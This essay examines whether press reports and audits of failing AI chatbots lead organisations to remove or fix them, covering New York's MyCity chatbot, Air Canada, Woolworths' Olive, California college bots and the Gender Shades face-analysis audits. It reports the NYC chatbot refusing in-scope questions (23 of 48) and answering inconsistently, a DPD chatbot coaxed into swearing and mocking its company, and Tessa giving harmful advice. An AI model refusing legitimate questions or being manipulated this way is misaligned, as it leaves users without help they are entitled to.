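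City auditors then retested the chatbot for the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), as part of a review of the whole MyCity project, which had cost more than $100 million. They used some of the questions that the press had reported it answering badly, and found that it was still inconsistent. When they asked where a restaurant could put its rubbish, it said that it knew only about city government topics, but when they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. The technology office's own review had found that the chatbot did not answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered. By turning away more questions, the chatbot may have avoided some wrong answers but left those questions unanswered.

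The auditors and the technology office also disagreed about how satisfied users were. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and gave 70 "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" ratings. The auditors reported that 71% of the ratings (50 of 70) were negative. The office said that negative feedback was about 2.25% of all responses, which is roughly 50 out of 2,200. Neither figure is an error rate. Annoyed users may be more likely to rate an answer, and users who don't rate it may be unhappy or unaware that it was wrong.

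The office also claimed more than 95% accuracy. The auditors recalculated the figure using the number of questions asked as the denominator and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one to test the chatbot systematically for inaccurate and inconsistent answers.

### Why did the city remove it?

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026. On 28 January he held a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap over two years (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Details "Adams Budget Crisis"*, 2026). When reporters pressed him for possible cuts, he named the chatbot and called it "functionally unusable". The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reports that, according to his spokesperson, a member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting on the chatbot and suggested cutting it to save money.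 The city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after the first investigation.

Cost alone does little to explain the plan to cut the chatbot. Mamdani put the cost at around half a million dollars, about one 24,000th of the budget gap. Building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, so most of his figure may have been money the city had already spent and couldn't recover. The chatbot's running costs were unclear. Mamdani said that cutting it would not close the gap, and presented it as an example of his predecessor's wasteful spending.

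The reporting explains why such a small item came to the mayor's attention. The spokesperson's account is unusually direct evidence that journalism influenced a decision, although she gave it to one of the newsrooms that had done the reporting. The audit, published only a month earlier, might have drawn the new mayor's attention to the chatbot anyway, but it too drew on the earlier press coverage for some of its test questions.

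The change of government best explains the timing. Adams knew about the same failures for 21 months and responded by adding warnings, making repairs and expanding the range of subjects the chatbot covered. He had promoted the chatbot, so removing it would have meant admitting a mistake, whereas Mamdani could remove it and blame Adams. If Adams had stayed in office, the chatbot would probably have stayed online, since his technology office had just rejected the audit and was asking for another $81 million for MyCity.

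### Quick withdrawals

Some organisations act much faster. In November 2022 Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, three days after its launch. Researchers had been posting false but scientific-sounding text it produced. The French chatbot Lucie went offline in January 2025, within days of its launch, after users mocked answers such as one about cows' eggs. The parcel company DPD disabled its chatbot in January 2024, soon after a customer got it to swear and to write a poem criticising the company (University of Sydney, *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'*, 2026).

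Galactica and Lucie were new and free, so few people could have come to depend on them, and their makers could present them as research. Anyone could also see that the models' answers were ridiculous, whereas spotting the error in the New York chatbot's confident answer about tips takes some knowledge of New York law. The city had also promised businesses a service, so it couldn't as easily call the chatbot an experiment, though it did label it a beta test.

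Makers of larger products have tended to withdraw only the part that people complained about. In January 2025 Apple paused its AI summaries of news notifications after the BBC complained about a false headline that appeared under its name. In January 2026 Google removed its AI summaries for some health searches after The Guardian reported misleading ones. Both companies kept AI summaries in the rest of their products. The timing suggests that the criticism influenced both decisions, but the companies may also have had other reasons.

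### Repair without withdrawal

The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths also made a limited fix. In February 2026, customers reported that its assistant, Olive, had been talking about its mother and uncle. In a statement quoted in Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*, the company said an employee had written the responses several years earlier to make conversations about birthdays more personal, and that it had removed them because of customer feedback.

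This was easy to fix because the stories came from a script, not from the language model. The University of Sydney article reports that further testing had also found Olive giving wrong prices for basic items. That problem matters more to someone on a tight budget, and deleting a script would not solve it. Woolworths' statement covered only the birthday responses. That same week, the company had told investors it planned a larger role for Olive, with help from Google.

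Reports can therefore lead an organisation to fix the failure that attracts attention and leave a more harmful one unfixed. Criticism of Olive worked for the problem involving the mother, but it may not have worked for the one involving prices.

### Continued use in California's colleges

California's community colleges have kept chatbots that often disappoint students. Reporters tested several for The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026). The chatbots usually answered common questions well but did worse on specific ones. East Los Angeles College's chatbot named a president who had left the post the year before. Fresno City College's chatbot gave a useful answer to a question about free food only if the question contained a particular typo.

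Officials defended the chatbots by pointing to how much people use them, and said paying staff to answer the same questions around the clock would cost far more. The table gives rough costs per conversation, calculated from the contracts and monthly use that The Markup reports.

| College district | Approximate cost per year | Conversations per month | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | $475,000 | 5,000–7,000 | About $6.60 |
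| State Center (includes Fresno) | $290,000, including other services | 5,000 | About $4.80 |
| Santa Monica | $57,000 | 4,000 | About $1.20 |

Santa Monica's chatbot cost the least and did best in the reporters' tests. It searches the college's website for answers, whereas the Los Angeles district's chatbot relied on a list of questions and answers that staff had to keep up to date. The comparison is rough because the contracts cover different services, but it suggests that the Los Angeles district wasn't getting better answers for the extra money.

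Betsy Regalado, an official in the Los Angeles district, said the district would keep supporting the chatbot as long as people used it heavily. A count of conversations also includes the ones that fail. A student who asks the same question three times because the first two answers were useless adds three to the monthly total. If only half of the conversations in Los Angeles helped the student, each useful one would cost about $13, and some of the other students would still contact staff.

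The colleges made changes. The Los Angeles district planned to move to a newer system from the same supplier, at no extra cost, under a contract that runs until 2029. The article describes this plan, so its publication can't have caused the plan. When a reporter asked Santa Monica's chatbot about mental health counselling, it failed to mention the college's wellbeing centre. It did mention the centre by the time the article appeared, and the reporter's question may well have prompted that correction.

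### Embarrassment

These cases suggest several ways a report can influence an organisation. The fastest is embarrassment. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against automated systems, including chatbots, facial recognition and programs that allocate benefits. They built a timeline of each campaign from public documents and found that the systems' owners responded sooner when criticism was highly visible, and were less likely to solve the problem if they dealt with critics in private.

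Their cases include Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association. When a user posted on Instagram that it had given her harmful advice, an association vice-president accused her of lying. Other users objected, the vice-president withdrew the comment, and the association later abandoned the chatbot. Two weeks after the Associated Press wrote about possible racial bias in a similar tool, Oregon officials stopped using a program that screened reports of child abuse and neglect.

 

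Of the 40 systems, 24 had been abandoned in at least one place. Johnson and colleagues chose well-documented cases from a range of fields, so that 60% doesn't measure how often campaigns succeed. Few owners publicly explained their decisions, but those who did often mentioned harm.

### Liability

A chatbot's failure can also cost its operator money in court. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket after a death in the family and claim the reduced bereavement fare later. The airline didn't allow this and refused to pay, so Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

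The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, too little to make a large airline abandon a useful chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 wrong answers a year, customers act on one in ten, and one in a hundred of those leads to a successful claim for the same amount. Those ten claims would cost the company about C$8,100 a year. Claims over medical or financial advice could be far larger, and the publicity around *Moffatt v. Air Canada* probably did the airline more harm than the award.

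At a panel discussion in March 2024, Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small business services, mentioned the case of Air Canada's chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government." He saw the risk, but it didn't make him doubt the city's own chatbot, which he said had already earned people's trust.

Courts can force an organisation that isn't embarrassed to stop using a system, but they are slow. Johnson and colleagues found that cases decided by courts or regulators took significantly longer, often several years. The news story in Longoni and colleagues' experiment was about a program that cut disabled people's home care in Arkansas. The state abandoned it three years after introducing it. In a similar case in Idaho, the lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement, which few people who get a wrong answer from a chatbot could afford.

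### Contracts and budgets

An organisation with a multi-year contract may save little by switching a chatbot off early. When the contract comes up for renewal, or a new government reviews its spending, someone has to justify paying for the chatbot again. A failure report from two years earlier can then have more influence than it had when it was published, as happened in New York.

Contracts can also keep a chatbot in use despite criticism. California's fire protection agency, Cal Fire, has a chatbot that answers questions about wildfires. The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) found that its answers could change when reporters reworded a question without changing the meaning. Procurement records showed that the agency planned to keep the chatbot until at least 2027. The Los Angeles district's contract, which runs to 2029, made it easy for the district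 to accept the supplier's next product and gave it less reason to look for another supplier.

### Companies named in an audit and companies left out

None of these cases shows what would have happened without the report. The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from software that classifies faces as male or female. Gender Shades, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (Face++) in May 2017 on photographs of members of parliament. The products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers told the companies the results in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018.

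*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% |

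All three named companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The researchers had not released the test photographs, so the companies couldn't have improved their scores by training on them. In August 2018 the error rates for the same group were 22.5% at Kairos and 31.4% at Amazon, which had not been named.

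The missing figures in the table are a serious weakness. To estimate the effect of being named, a researcher would compare how much each group improved:

$$\text{effect} = (N_{2017} - N_{2018}) - (U_{2017} - U_{2018})$$

Here $N$ is the average error rate of the named companies and $U$ that of the unnamed ones. The named companies improved by about 7.2 percentage points on average. Nobody knows $U_{2017}$, because the first audit didn't test Amazon or Kairos. If their average error rate was 8% in 2017, they hardly improved, and the effect of being named was close to 7 points. If it was 15%, they improved as much as the named companies, and being named had no effect. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to name.

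Even so, the audit probably had some effect, because the named companies released updates quickly and the gains were especially large for the group that the audit had highlighted. *Saving Face* (2020) adds evidence from a later round. By then Amazon had also been through a public audit and released an update. Both Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups on gender classification, the task that the audits had tested. The paper suggests that audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks that outsiders test.

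This is a bigger problem for chatbots because people can ask them about anything. A face classifier chooses between two labels, so its maker can collect more photographs of the people it misclassifies and measure the improvement, but a chatbot's maker can correct the answer about housing vouchers without improving the answer about tips. A college or city that rents a chatbot can't retrain the model. Its users also can't switch to a rival city's chatbot, whereas the face-analysis companies were competing for the same customers.

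Chatbots also improve so often that a better score after a report could be due to an update that was already planned. The BBC found fewer problems in its second round of tests, but it had named all four assistants in the first, so there was no unnamed group for comparison. An auditor could create one by testing ten chatbots, publishing the results for five chosen at random, and testing all ten again six months later. Withholding the other five results for six months would be hard to justify if any of those failures were dangerous.

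### What do surveys of companies show?

Surveys could show how common withdrawals are, including those that never reach the news. Sinch (2026), which sells messaging and calling services to businesses, announced in May that 74% of enterprises had shut down or rolled back an AI agent that communicated with customers. The survey ran in January and February and drew its 2,527 respondents, all senior managers at large companies in ten countries, from an independent panel.

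The 74% is a share of the companies that had put such an agent into use, according to *Production is where the real story starts* (Sinch, 2026), a chapter of the full report. The press release says 62% of companies had agents in use. If the two figures cover the same group, about 46% of all companies surveyed had withdrawn one.

The question, whether an agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure", also covers very different events. A company that restored the previous version for an afternoon counts the same as one that stopped using chatbots. A company with many agents is also more likely to answer yes. If each agent has a 10% chance of being withdrawn at some point, independently of the others, a company that has run 13 of them has a 75% chance of having withdrawn at least one (1 − 0.9¹³).

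That could help explain a result that surprised Sinch. Among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature, 81% had withdrawn an agent. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which may be right, but these companies may also have run more agents or run them for longer. Managers also rated their own safeguards, and those who had recently dealt with a failure may have been the most likely to have improved them.

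Companies blamed withdrawals on data leaks more often than on wrong answers. About 31% of the companies gave leaks of personal or customer data as the reason, 21% gave hallucination or risk to the brand, and 17% said that they couldn't trace what the agent had done. The 21% who gave hallucination or brand risk account for just over a quarter of the withdrawals. None of the listed answers mentioned journalists, researchers or other outside critics, so the survey gives no evidence that their reports caused any of the withdrawals. Failures did not put companies off AI in general, since 98% said that they were increasing their investment in AI communications in 2026.

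Carey (2026) points out in *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents* that Sinch sells communications infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that satisfaction with such infrastructure was the strongest predictor of success with AI agents. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* says the 74% figure echoes an earlier analysis by the research firm Gartner, which suggested that companies were retreating from AI customer service and rehiring people. Gartner's analysis supports the idea that some companies change their minds, but it doesn't support the 74% figure or show that the companies were responding to outside reports.

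A more useful survey would ask each company whether one named chatbot is still in use and what first alerted managers to its failures. It would also distinguish repairs from permanent withdrawals. Managers might still give a respectable reason for their decision, such as cost, when the real reason was an embarrassing article.

### Decisions that leave no record

Famous cases are a biased sample, and the bias can go either way. Suppose 30 organisations drop their plans for a chatbot after reading about New York's, and three others switch off one they already have. The three withdrawals might make the news, but the 30 cancelled plans almost certainly won't, because nobody outside those organisations knew about them. Counting only public withdrawals would miss 30 of the 33 organisations that changed course.

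Suppose local reporters find serious mistakes in 100 chatbots. Ninety stay online unchanged, and ten are taken offline. National newspapers cover only the ten, because a mayor closing a chatbot is usually more newsworthy than a college keeping one. Anyone who collected the well-known cases would conclude that reports nearly always get chatbots taken offline, although in this example only one in ten did.

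Johnson and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by including 16 systems that were still in use, and some that their owners had abandoned before launch. But they had to rely on public documents, and they suspect that owners had undisclosed reasons for abandoning systems, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial forecasts. Their study would also miss any company that cancelled a chatbot without announcing it, for example because its lawyers had read about the Air Canada case.

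These missing decisions would be easiest to find in public bodies, because many publish their contracts and meeting minutes. A researcher could list the cities that were considering a chatbot in early 2024 and find out which ones went ahead. To learn whether New York's experience had influenced the others, the researcher would probably have to interview the officials who decided, and some of them will have left.
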